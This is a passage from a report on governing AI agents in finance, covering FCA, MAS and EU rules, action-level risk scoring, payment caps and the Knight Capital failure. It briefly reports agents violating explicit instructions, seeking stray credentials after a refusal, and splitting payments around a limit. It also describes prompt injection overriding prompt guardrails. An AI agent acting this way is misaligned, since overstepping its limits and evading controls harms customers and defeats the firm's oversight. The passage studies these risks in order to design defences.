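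Most of the requirements come from two existing sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes a named person responsible for each important part of a firm. The FCA can act against that person if the firm broke a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

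The motor insurer's agent shows how the two work together. Suppose a repair company changes its invoice form, and the agent mistakes a box on the new form for a withdrawal of the claim. It closes 30 valid claims a day for two months (44 working days), or about 1,320 in total. Customers lose money that the insurer owes them, which is the kind of harm the Consumer Duty exists to prevent. The FCA could then ask what the manager responsible for claims had done to prevent it. She would be in a fairly strong position if she could produce her decision to let the agent close claims, the reasons for it and the results of regular checks on closed files. Her position would be much weaker if she had assumed that the software supplier tested for such errors.

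According to Albu, firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks the systems create, and what controls they need to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". Real-time control is important for agents that write to live systems. The insurer could find the error after two months by checking a sample of closed claims every quarter, but a daily count of closures could reveal it within days.

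A firm that buys an agent from a supplier is still responsible for it. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes the FCA's view that responsibility must sit clearly within the SM&CR even where a firm outsources the system. This is difficult for the buyer because the supplier may update the agent without explaining the change or refuse to reveal how it works. The buyer can still negotiate for notice of changes or keep payment permissions in its own software. The FCA has also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

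Firms must also prepare to deal with agents on the other side of a transaction. If a policyholder asked a personal AI agent to pay a renewal premium, the insurer would need a way to tell that it was dealing with an agent, establish what the customer had consented to and what the agent was allowed to do, and offer help if something went wrong. Albu reports that the FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The FCA does not ban these payments. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers suggests several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits set in advance.

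A technology company that offers such an agent may itself need the FCA's permission. Albu lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that can require it, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The FCA also warns that a product that starts out only giving information may later gain functions that bring it under regulation, much as a new tool can move an agent into the EU's high-risk category.

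The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) is the more practical document. It sets out good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA published it on 19 October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running when something fails). At the end of November the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

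In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, concluded from the October publication that insurers' governance has to distinguish between the many uses of AI across the business, because each brings different risks. By that reasoning, a single AI policy for the whole insurer would not be proportionate, since it would treat an agent that summarises files the same as one that pays claims.

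### Singapore's draft and the strictest rule

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal is separate from IMDA's framework for agents, which covers all sectors and has no legal force. The MAS draft applies to all financial institutions and explicitly includes AI agents, so it covers areas that SR 26-2 does not.

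Under the draft MAS guidelines, a firm keeps an inventory of its AI uses and rates each one on three measures: the impact if it goes wrong, the complexity of the technology, and how far the firm relies on it. The rating determines how strict the controls need to be. Reliance is a useful measure because it is close to autonomy. The insurer relies far more on an agent that issues payments without review than on one whose payments a clerk reviews, even when the amounts are the same. MAS proposed to give firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the final guidelines, which may differ from the draft.

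Regulators take their strictest position on medicines manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Annex 22, on artificial intelligence, to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which tell drug makers how to produce medicines of consistent quality. It accepted comments until October 2025. The draft says that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

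An agent that decides whether a batch of tablets has passed its tests, or alters the batch record, would almost certainly fall under that ban. An agent that writes training material probably would not, but for such non-critical uses the draft requires qualified staff to take responsibility for ensuring the output is suitable.

Drug makers test equipment to show that it works, and they expect the same input to give the same result every time. Draft Annex 22 therefore allows only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs and don't keep learning during use. Language models usually fail the first condition because their output is partly random. This condition is a little crude, since developers can remove much of the randomness and still have a model that makes mistakes. A model that repeats the same error on every batch isn't safer than one that errs occasionally. But errors are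 much easier to find and investigate when results are repeatable, and a manufacturer that can't reproduce a failure may struggle to show that it has fixed it.

The draft shows that proportionality can lead to a prohibition. If the harm is serious enough and no one can yet show that the control works, keeping the agent away from the record may be the only proportionate choice. But a ban on language models would rule out an agent even if it made fewer errors than the staff who now do the work.

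### Are the existing rules enough?

British regulators have openly disagreed with Parliament over whether general principles can govern AI. The FCA has consistently said it doesn't intend to write rules specific to AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the financial regulators share the view that existing rules, including those on outsourcing and operational resilience, already cover the risks. Rusu told Reuters in December 2025 that the FCA would use the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

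The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the regulators, disagreed in January 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach and concluded that they were "not doing enough". The committee said this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance that senior managers need before they use AI. It did not ask for a British version of the AI Act. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), by Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, points out that David Geale of the FCA had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, but the FCA had not explained what being responsible required them to do. *FCA Urged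 To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that legal experts raised the same problem that month.

Firms want clarity but disagree about how much. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from the industry body TheCityUK, asks for targeted explanations of how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply to particular uses of AI. Some members would welcome non-binding worked examples, while others want the FCA to clarify only where there is evidence of a problem. The second group's caution makes sense, because firms can come to treat an example as a rule, and an example about today's agents may fit next year's badly.

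The FCA had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, shifted the discussion from AI in general to delegation. According to Freshfields (2026), its central insight is that AI is moving from helping people with tasks to acting on behalf of firms and customers. *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, by Manchanda and Lovegrove, explains the review's five-step scale of autonomy, which begins with a person using AI as a tool.

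The Mills Review accepted part of each side's case. It says that several existing regimes, including the SM&CR and the Consumer Duty, will come under increasing pressure as AI becomes more autonomous, but it recommends a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of them, as quoted by Freshfields. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that both regimes will stay as they are, with the FCA expected to clarify how they apply. The FCA will also review which activities need its permission, within three to six months of the report. The existing rules are weakest in this area because the SM&CR doesn't cover managers at technology companies that the FCA doesn't regulate.

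The FCA's October guidance met the committee's deadline but settles only part of the dispute. A senior manager can now compare the firm's agents with examples of good and poor practice. The examples aren't a minimum standard, so the manager still can't be sure beforehand that a particular set of controls will count as reasonable steps. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms, and that lawyers expect it to take a tougher line. Critics could say that failings on this scale prove the principles were too vague to follow. The FCA could reply that it found the failings under the existing rules and can use those rules to punish them.

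The EU's experience partly supports the FCA's flexible approach. EU legislators wrote detailed duties in advance, then had to postpone them by 16 months for stand-alone systems because the standards weren't ready. British firms have had enforceable, though vague, duties throughout. But flexible rules depend on a regulator that keeps explaining them. Albu reports that when the FCA published its page on agents, it acknowledged that firms were already moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them.

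## How is the strength of a control matched to the risk of an action?

Regulators leave each firm to estimate the harm its AI could do, so the firm first has to decide whether to rate the language model, the whole agent or each action the agent can take. For an agent with write access, rating each action is most useful, because the same agent can add a note to a file and move money a few seconds later.

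Rating the model alone misses most of the risk, which depends on what the agent can access and do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that an agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. They argue that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

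A single rating for the whole agent puts the same controls on its low-risk and high-risk actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places a typical tool-using agent in its high-risk tier, mainly because such agents reach many systems and can leak data in several ways. If the motor insurer gave its claims agent a high-risk rating, staff would have to check the agent's notes as carefully as its payments. Under a medium rating, changes to bank details would get controls designed for notes.

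Formulas for scoring whole agents can also mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a weight of 0.5 to a tool that reads internal data and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. If a firm added up the weights, an agent with 40 reading tools would score 20, four times as much as an agent whose only tool sends wire transfers. The paper replaces the sum with a bounded score for this reason. Whole-agent ratings are still useful for keeping an inventory and deciding who must approve a deployment.

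### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework for AI agents gives firms more help with the rating than most regulators do. The ministry above IMDA announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it in June. It is voluntary. The law firm CMS, in CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, calls it a best-practice guide. It covers four areas:

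- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The firm decides whether the task suits an agent at all, since ordinary software may do it better, and then limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to choose its own steps.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. The firm divides responsibility among executives, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers, and decides where a person must approve.
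- Implement technical controls and processes. The firm builds in safeguards, tests whole workflows repeatedly, releases the agent gradually and monitors it in use.
- Enable end-user responsibility. The firm tells customers that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if it goes wrong. It also trains employees, partly so that they can still do the work if the agent fails.

The risk factors belong to the first area. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad an error would be and how likely it is.

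| Makes an error more harmful | Makes an error more likely |
|---|---|
| A task with little tolerance for mistakes, such as a financial transaction | Freedom to plan the work instead of following a set procedure |
| Access to sensitive data | A complex task, with many steps or difficult judgements |
| Access to external systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Exposure to external systems, which may contain prompt injections |
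| Write access, or a wide choice of actions | An outside supplier, which limits what the firm can see and control |
| Changes that are hard to reverse | A complex system, such as several interacting agents |

IMDA applies these factors to a use case as a whole, but a firm can adapt them to individual actions. Most of the factors on the right describe the agent, so the firm can estimate them once. Several on the left differ from tool to tool, so the firm needs to estimate them separately for each action. The framework has no weights or cut-offs, so two firms could use the same list and choose different controls. Under the framework, some risk will remain, and each firm decides whether that is tolerable.

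The four degrees of human involvement, which range from approving every action to only observing, also make more sense for single actions than for a whole agent. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual actions such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Taken literally, this recommendation would require staff to approve all 1,000 of the insurer's daily payments, but one of the four degrees requires approval only for payments above a set amount.

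### Why instructions are the weakest control

Suppose the insurer wants to stop its agent from changing bank details wrongly. It could build the limit into the system's structure by not giving the agent a tool for changing them. It could keep the tool and add a fixed rule, so that the tool gateway blocks changes for any payee with a payment due that week. Or it could instruct the agent in its prompt to change bank details only after proof of identity.

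IMDA prefers structural or rule-based controls to prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions, because they work without relying on the model to follow them. The model processes an instruction as text, like the rest of its input, so a prompt injection can override it, and the model may stop applying it during a long task. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that guardrails in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". Users also tend to word these guardrails differently, so the same limit can vary across a company. The agents at Replit and PocketOS both violated explicit instructions.

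No simple rule can detect an insulting letter to a bereaved customer, but a second model that reads the draft may do better. IMDA accepts model-based checks where a firm can't define the harm in advance, and advises adding monitoring or human review wherever a control is less reliable.

### Research schemes that rate each action

Several researchers go further than IMDA by tying each kind of action to a default treatment. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes. The software assigns the class from the tool's specification, based on whether the action moves money and how much, whether it binds an outside party, and whether it overwrites data that someone could restore. It does not use the model's description of the action.

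Each class of action has a safe default. Reading, adding data and small payments go ahead. The software does a dry run of a change to existing data, recording the difference without applying it, and only logs a destructive action. A large payment becomes a draft for a person to sign, and a commitment to an outside party goes straight to a person. Chen ranks such commitments above large payments because a firm can put a price on lost money but can't withdraw a promise on its own. The software also counts each risky action against a fixed reserve, and uses the safe default when the reserve can't cover the action.

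Chen tried the scheme on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. In a live test, three models proposed changes to a real database, and the scheme prevented losses from all three when the reserve was small. But a small reserve makes the software refuse most risky actions, so this result is better evidence that the gate works than that the seven classes are right.

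*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates actions by how well someone could recover from them. The agent can take an action on its own if it has no effect, and can take a restorable action and then notify someone. If a further action can make up for the effect at a known cost, the agent asks first or draws on a pre-approved budget. If recovery is hard, it must ask every time, and it never takes an irreversible action autonomously. An action counts as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

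The researchers' recovery experiments show why an undo button isn't enough. In all eight cases, an agent edited a file, a second writer edited it again, and restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the second writer's work. The researchers' classification software also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but this is weaker evidence because they derived the expected answers from the same rules.

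Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes and rank changes to access rights above movements of money, because such changes increase what an agent can do next. Their paper is a working draft, and they still want to find out how consistently different reviewers would apply the classes.

MAS backed a similar idea in July 2026 when it published SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). Fintech News Singapore describes it as a way to authorise agents' actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the actions are carried out. SAFR creates no duties because it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Neither Chen nor Waghmare and Sufi measured whether their ratings reduced losses at a working company.

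### Rating the claims agent's seven actions

The insurer can combine these ideas in a simple scorecard. It rates each action from 1 (least worrying) to 3 on four questions:

- Severity: how much harm could one wrong action do?
- Reversibility: how hard would it be to undo the consequences, including any outside the database?
- Reach: how many people, payments or other systems would the error affect?
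- Detectability: how long would the error probably go unnoticed?

Detectability is not among IMDA's risk factors, but it matters here because many losses grow until somebody notices them.

The agent may act alone if the total is 4 to 6. At 7 to 9, it acts and staff review the action later, perhaps by checking a sample. At 10 or 11, the tool gateway holds the action until a person approves it. At 12, the agent may never take the action. Any action with a severity of 3 needs at least approval, since low scores on the other factors could otherwise offset a serious harm in the total.

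| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Detectability | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Act alone |
| Add a note | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Act alone |
| Change a claim's status | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Act and be reviewed later |
| Correct an address | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Act and be reviewed later |
| Issue a small payment | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Act and be reviewed later |
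| Close a claim | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Ask first |
| Change a payee's bank details | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Never allowed |

A wrongly closed claim is hard to detect because its reminders stop. The payment row covers sums like the £640 repair bill. Larger payments need a limit above which the agent must ask for approval.

Changing bank details gets the worst score even though it moves no money. A wrong payment of £640 costs the insurer at most £640. Suppose the agent enters the wrong account for a garage that receives eight such payments a day, and the garage complains after 22 working days. By then the insurer would have sent 176 payments, totalling £112,640, to the wrong account. Each would have passed the usual checks, because the claim was genuine, the amount was right and the payee was the garage. Staff could restore the old account number in seconds, but they might never recover the money.

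Chen's scheme would also treat the change more strictly than a small payment, which goes ahead automatically. Waghmare and Sufi tell assessors to consider the consequences of a change as well as the database field, which would put this change in a stricter class than "restorable". An assessor who looked only at the field might call it restorable.

The insurer treats changes to bank details more strictly than "ask first". The agent has no tool for the change and passes the request to an employee, who can ring the garage on a number already on file. Under "ask first", the approver would probably see an account number that the agent had taken from an email, with nothing to show whether a fraudster wrote it.

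### Where the ratings can fail

Steps that are harmless individually can cause harm in sequence. Suppose a forged email persuades the agent to correct a policyholder's address. When the agent later changes the claim's status, the system posts a letter with the claim number to the fraudster. He rings the insurer, quotes the number to prove his identity and asks an employee to change the bank details. The agent did only what it was permitted to do at each step. The harmful sequence can also be split between agents. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it, though none could do all three alone.

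Organizations can rate the risk of whole workflows as well as single actions. For example, an insurer could require approval for any letter that goes to an address the agent changed in the past two weeks. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this kind on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an agent had read any data, the rule required approval for every later action that could send data to an unapproved destination. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify that action. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18.

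The improvement depends entirely on treating visits to web pages as a possible leak, and it covers only 29 of the 47 successful attacks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule added nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule had already produced. Of the 770 harmless tasks that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interrupting anyone. A company that adopted either rule unchanged would lose much of the time the agent was meant to save.

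*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military agents, proposes a budget for irreversible effects. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop for fresh authorisation when its total score reaches a limit. This would catch a long run of moderately risky actions but would probably miss the fraudster's letter, because two small steps were enough for that fraud to work.

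Context can also change the risk of an action. Closing a claim that the insurer has paid in full is routine, but closing one while an injured passenger is still in hospital could do serious harm. Both actions use the same tool, so they would get the same rating under a method based on the tool's name and description, as in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026). *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) instead rates each call together with its details, so a deletion limited by a filter can rank below one with no filter. The insurer could let the agent close fully paid claims without asking and keep "ask first" for everything else. Waghmare and Sufi similarly put any call their software doesn't recognise in the strictest class.

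*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns, however, that very fine categories become a maintenance burden, while coarse ones block safe actions. Having a model judge each call as it arrives would avoid writing so many rules, but the published error rates are high. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared several methods using GPT-4o. The paper's own method missed 4% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 37% of harmless ones. Another method, Sentinel, missed 5% and flagged 90%. Even at a 37% false-alarm rate, the insurer's staff would have to look at roughly 370 harmless payments a day. GPT-4o is now well out of date, and newer models may do much better.

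Here too, firms have an incentive to grade their own risks low. If the team that built the claims agent lowered the severity and detectability scores for closing a claim by one point each, the total would fall from 10 to 8 and the agent would no longer need approval. Each change would be easy to defend. Chen guards against one version of this by fixing the boundary between small and large payments in advance, so that a firm with a large reserve can't relabel large refunds as small.

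The more general remedy is to involve someone other than the builder, as in the American bank regulators' "effective challenge". In *The Controllability Trap*, developers build the scoring system and a procurement agency verifies the scores. Hsu and colleagues suggest independent assessors for riskier agents. At the insurer, the fraud or risk team could set the scores after hearing the builders' case.

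A second opinion won't necessarily settle a rating. In *Can You Undo It?*, one of the two authors reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI help. He agreed with 75, moved 67 to a stricter class and moved six to a more lenient one. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this as a test of independent agreement, because he mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested. But the result suggests that their definitions leave plenty of room for judgement.

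An independent risk team that gets blamed for losses but not for delays will tend to score everything high, and staff who receive too many approval requests may start approving them out of habit. The insurer can correct for this by comparing the risk scores with the results of later reviews. If checks on several thousand address corrections turn up almost no errors, the team can review fewer of them. IMDA also advises a fresh review when the model, the tools or the business changes. If the insurer began to cover taxis, for example, a wrongly closed claim could cost a driver weeks of income, so the team would need to reconsider which claims the agent may close alone.

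## Where should payment limits and other thresholds be set?

The motor insurer lets its claims agent issue small payments without human approval, so it has to decide what counts as small. It can limit the value of each payment, and it can also set limits on totals, sudden changes, unusual payments and uncertainty. Each type of limit misses a different kind of error.

| Threshold | Example for the claims agent | What gets past it |
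|---|---|---|
| Value per action | Hold any payment of £1,000 or more | Many small wrong payments |
| Count or value per period | Hold payments once the past hour's total reaches £50,000 | A slow loss that never reaches the cap |
| Rate of change | Stop closing claims if closures double from one day to the next | An error that was there from the start |
| Deviation from normal | Hold a bill three times the usual cost of that repair | A wrong payment of an ordinary size |
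| Level of doubt | Hold a payment if the agent or a checker puts the chance of error above 2% | Confident mistakes |

Software can exactly enforce a limit on transaction value or on an hourly total, but a limit based on uncertainty relies on an estimate, which may be wrong in the cases where the limit is needed.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a clerk could check a payment before it leaves. Whether the check is worth making depends on four quantities:

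- p, the chance that the payment is wrong
- r, the share of errors that the reviewer catches
- L, the loss if a wrong payment goes through
- c, the cost of the review.

Without a review, the insurer expects to lose p × L, where p is the probability that a payment is wrong and L is the loss if it is. With a review, it spends c on the review and expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L, where r is the share of wrong payments the reviewer catches. The review is therefore cheaper when p × r × L is greater than c. If a wrong payment loses its full value, L is the amount paid, and the threshold is c / (p × r).

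Suppose a review takes a clerk about 12 minutes and costs £6 at £30 an hour. If 1% of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the threshold is £6 / (0.01 × 0.6), or £1,000, the payment size at which the expected loss prevented equals the cost of the review. On a typical day, 120 of the agent's 1,000 payments are at least that large, so reviewing them costs £720.

This reasoning appears in a cost-loss model that Murphy published in 1977, cited in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). In that model, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss the fault would cause. This version assumes a perfect reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, and its rule matches the insurer's if reviewers never spoil a correct payment. If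 reviewers introduced as many errors as they removed, no payment would be large enough to justify a review.

If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to £3,000, because a £6 check that misses four errors in five is worth its cost only on large payments. Payments between £1,000 and £3,000 are as risky as before but no longer have an effective control, so the insurer would probably do better to improve the reviews than to raise the limit. Raising the threshold from £1,000 to £2,000 is justified, however, if the insurer can recover half of any loss, because each error then costs half as much.

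The least certain number in the calculation is usually p, the error rate. If staff check 300 past payments and find three errors, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The threshold could then be anywhere from £350 to nearly £5,000. If they check 3,000 payments and find 30 errors, the range narrows to about £700 to £1,500. At £6 each, those checks cost £18,000, which is reasonable for an agent that pays out several hundred thousand pounds a day.

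A single threshold for all payments is also rather crude. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* concludes that no single level of confidence suits fields with different losses, review costs and reviewers. If the agent gets 0.2% of windscreen claims and 4% of multi-vehicle claims wrong, the same formula gives limits of £5,000 and £250 respectively.

Reviewers may also run out of time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a firm that can do only a fixed number of reviews should choose the cases with the largest expected saving, which are not always the largest payments. Reviews also make other work in the queue wait, and *Queue & AI* (2026) finds that this delay raises the level of risk at which a review is worthwhile. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as requests pile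 up, so the best threshold depends on how many cases it sends them.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only money that the insurer loses. Suppose the agent misreads a £3,000 repair bill as £300 and pays £300. The insurer is £2,700 better off, at least until the policyholder complains, and the error brings the payment under the £1,000 limit. A better rule would compare the limit with the larger of the sum claimed and the sum paid. The insurer could also increase L to account for the harm to a customer who urgently needs the rest of the money, though the amount would be a judgement.

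Legal duties don't depend on whether a review saves money. Under the UK's Consumer Duty, a firm that knew a certain kind of claim often went wrong would struggle to convince a regulator that the £6 cost of a check was a good reason to skip it. Where the law requires a person to approve an action, the threshold is zero and every case needs approval.

The formula also ignores the fact that errors can come in clusters. An average error rate of 1% may consist of months with hardly any errors and one week in which the agent misreads a new policy wording. In the earlier example of the missed £250 excess, one payment in five was wrong. During such a week, a review with a 60% catch rate would save £30 on average and cost £6, so every payment would be worth checking, whatever its size. But nobody knows that p has jumped until somebody finds the errors, and reviewers don't see most of them because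 the payments fall below the £1,000 limit.

### Why small payments need a cumulative cap

Each day the agent makes 880 payments below the threshold, averaging £400, so £352,000 is paid out without anyone reviewing it first. At the usual error rate, the expected daily loss is £3,520, which the insurer may be willing to accept. If a fault affected every payment, the insurer could lose the full £352,000 in a day.

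A cumulative cap limits an agent's total activity in a period, whatever the size of each action. Suppose the tool gateway holds any further unreviewed payments once the hour's total of unreviewed payments reaches £50,000. If staff detect a fault and stop the agent within two hours, the loss can't exceed £100,000. This bound doesn't require an estimate of p, and it holds even if every error has the same cause.

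An hourly cap has to cover the previous 60 minutes at every moment. If the total resets on the hour instead, a faulty agent could pay £50,000 at 9:59, another £50,000 after 10:00 and another after 11:00, for a total of £150,000 within two hours.

The cap's drawback is that it delays genuine payments. Over an eight-hour day, the agent's small payments average £44,000 an hour, so a cap of £50,000 an hour leaves only £6,000 to spare. In an hour that is 25% busier than usual, about a dozen policyholders or garages would have to wait, probably only until the next hour. But if a hailstorm tripled the number of claims, £82,000 of genuine payments would join the queue every hour, just when customers most needed the money. Somebody therefore needs authority to raise the cap for a fixed time after checking a sample of the waiting payments. Raising it to £150,000 would also triple the maximum loss,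 to £300,000, so the agent should not be able to raise the cap itself.

Splitting a payment into smaller ones defeats a per-payment limit. A dishonest garage could send three bills for £900 instead of one for £2,700. An agent might also split a payment, without dishonest intent, if the payment tool refused £2,700 and then accepted £900. The agents that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly went looking for a stray credential after the database refused a request, so a refusal may well lead an agent to look for another route.

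The usual remedy is to add up payments before comparing them with the limit. A total for each claim over 30 days would catch the three £900 bills and would seldom hold up an honest garage. A limit on the total for each payee is harder to set, because a busy garage may legitimately receive eight payments of £640 in a day. It makes more sense to compare each garage's total with its own normal level than with one fixed sum. A fraudster with several accounts and several false claims could still stay within all of these limits.

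An hourly cap also doesn't stop small losses that build up over time. If the agent wrongly paid out £2,000 a day, it could lose £44,000 in 22 working days without coming near the cap of £50,000 an hour, so the insurer still has to check samples of small payments afterwards.

### Knight Capital and the limits that nobody connected

Brokers faced the same problem with automated trading more than a decade earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 to make them control the risks of sending orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, showed what could happen without those controls. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

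Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and no one checked the work. On that server, a setting meant to activate the new code instead activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

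In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have caught almost nothing. The rule already required several other kinds of limit.

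| Rule 15c3-5 requires controls to block | What Knight had | Equivalent for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders beyond a set price or size | A price limit, which did not cover the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened | Hold payments of £1,000 or more |
| Excessive orders over a short period | No procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally | Hold payments beyond £50,000 an hour |
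| Apparent duplicates | No comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Hold a second payment for the same bill |
| Orders beyond total credit or capital limits | A $2 million limit on one account, with no automatic link to order entry | Hold all payments beyond a company-wide daily total |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated. At their average pace, the trades would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit relied on staff knowing it. Knight's monitoring screen did not display it, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

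Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, and automatic emails had mentioned the fault 97 times before then, though Knight had not designed them as alerts. The technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made those servers fail in the same way. Because staff may see a fault long before they can end it, the insurer should count its two hours up to the moment when payments stop.

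Knight agreed to pay $12 million, far less than its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Ten months before the failure, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It responded with changes aimed at that specific fault but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

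The comparison with Knight's router holds for thresholds because a cap limits the total that goes out, regardless of why the software went wrong. This is true even though the router was conventional software with a fault that engineers could reproduce, and an agent may be less predictable.

### Can a proof enforce the limits?

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes enforcing trading limits with Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. An AI model translates a firm's written policies into Lean. Each action an agent proposes then goes ahead only if Lean's checker confirms a proof that the action satisfies every policy.

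Rashie argues that this would satisfy Rule 15c3-5, but the paper describes a design and a plan for introducing it, and reports no trial of the design. The quoted speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules. The paper also wrongly describes the rule as a response to Knight's failure, which happened almost two years after the SEC adopted it.

A proof can establish that an action obeys the rule as coded, but not that the code matches what the policy's author meant. If the translation turned "no more than £1,000 per claim" into "no more than £1,000 per payment", the checker would approve three payments of £900 on one claim, because each obeys the coded rule. Rashie acknowledges that the translation is the main weak point and describes how an attacker might exploit it, for example by planting text that leads the AI model to treat a forbidden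 action as a permitted one.

For a single limit of £1,000, comparing the amount with the limit works as well as a proof. Proofs could be more useful where dozens of rules interact and a firm wants to know that no combination allows a forbidden trade. They would not have helped with Knight's $2 million limit, which failed because nobody had connected it to the router.

### How well does an agent know when it is wrong?

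A limit on value treats all £640 payments alike. In principle, the insurer could do better by estimating the chance of error in each one. If a review still costs £6 and catches 60% of errors, checking a £640 payment saves money on average once the chance of error exceeds about 1.6%. The estimate would therefore have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, which is hard to do.

Confidence scores can be poorly calibrated, or they can fail to separate risky actions from safe ones. A score is calibrated if actions rated 90% turn out right 90% of the time, and a firm can often correct poor calibration by comparing past scores with results. But if right and wrong actions get the same scores, adjusting the scores can't separate them.

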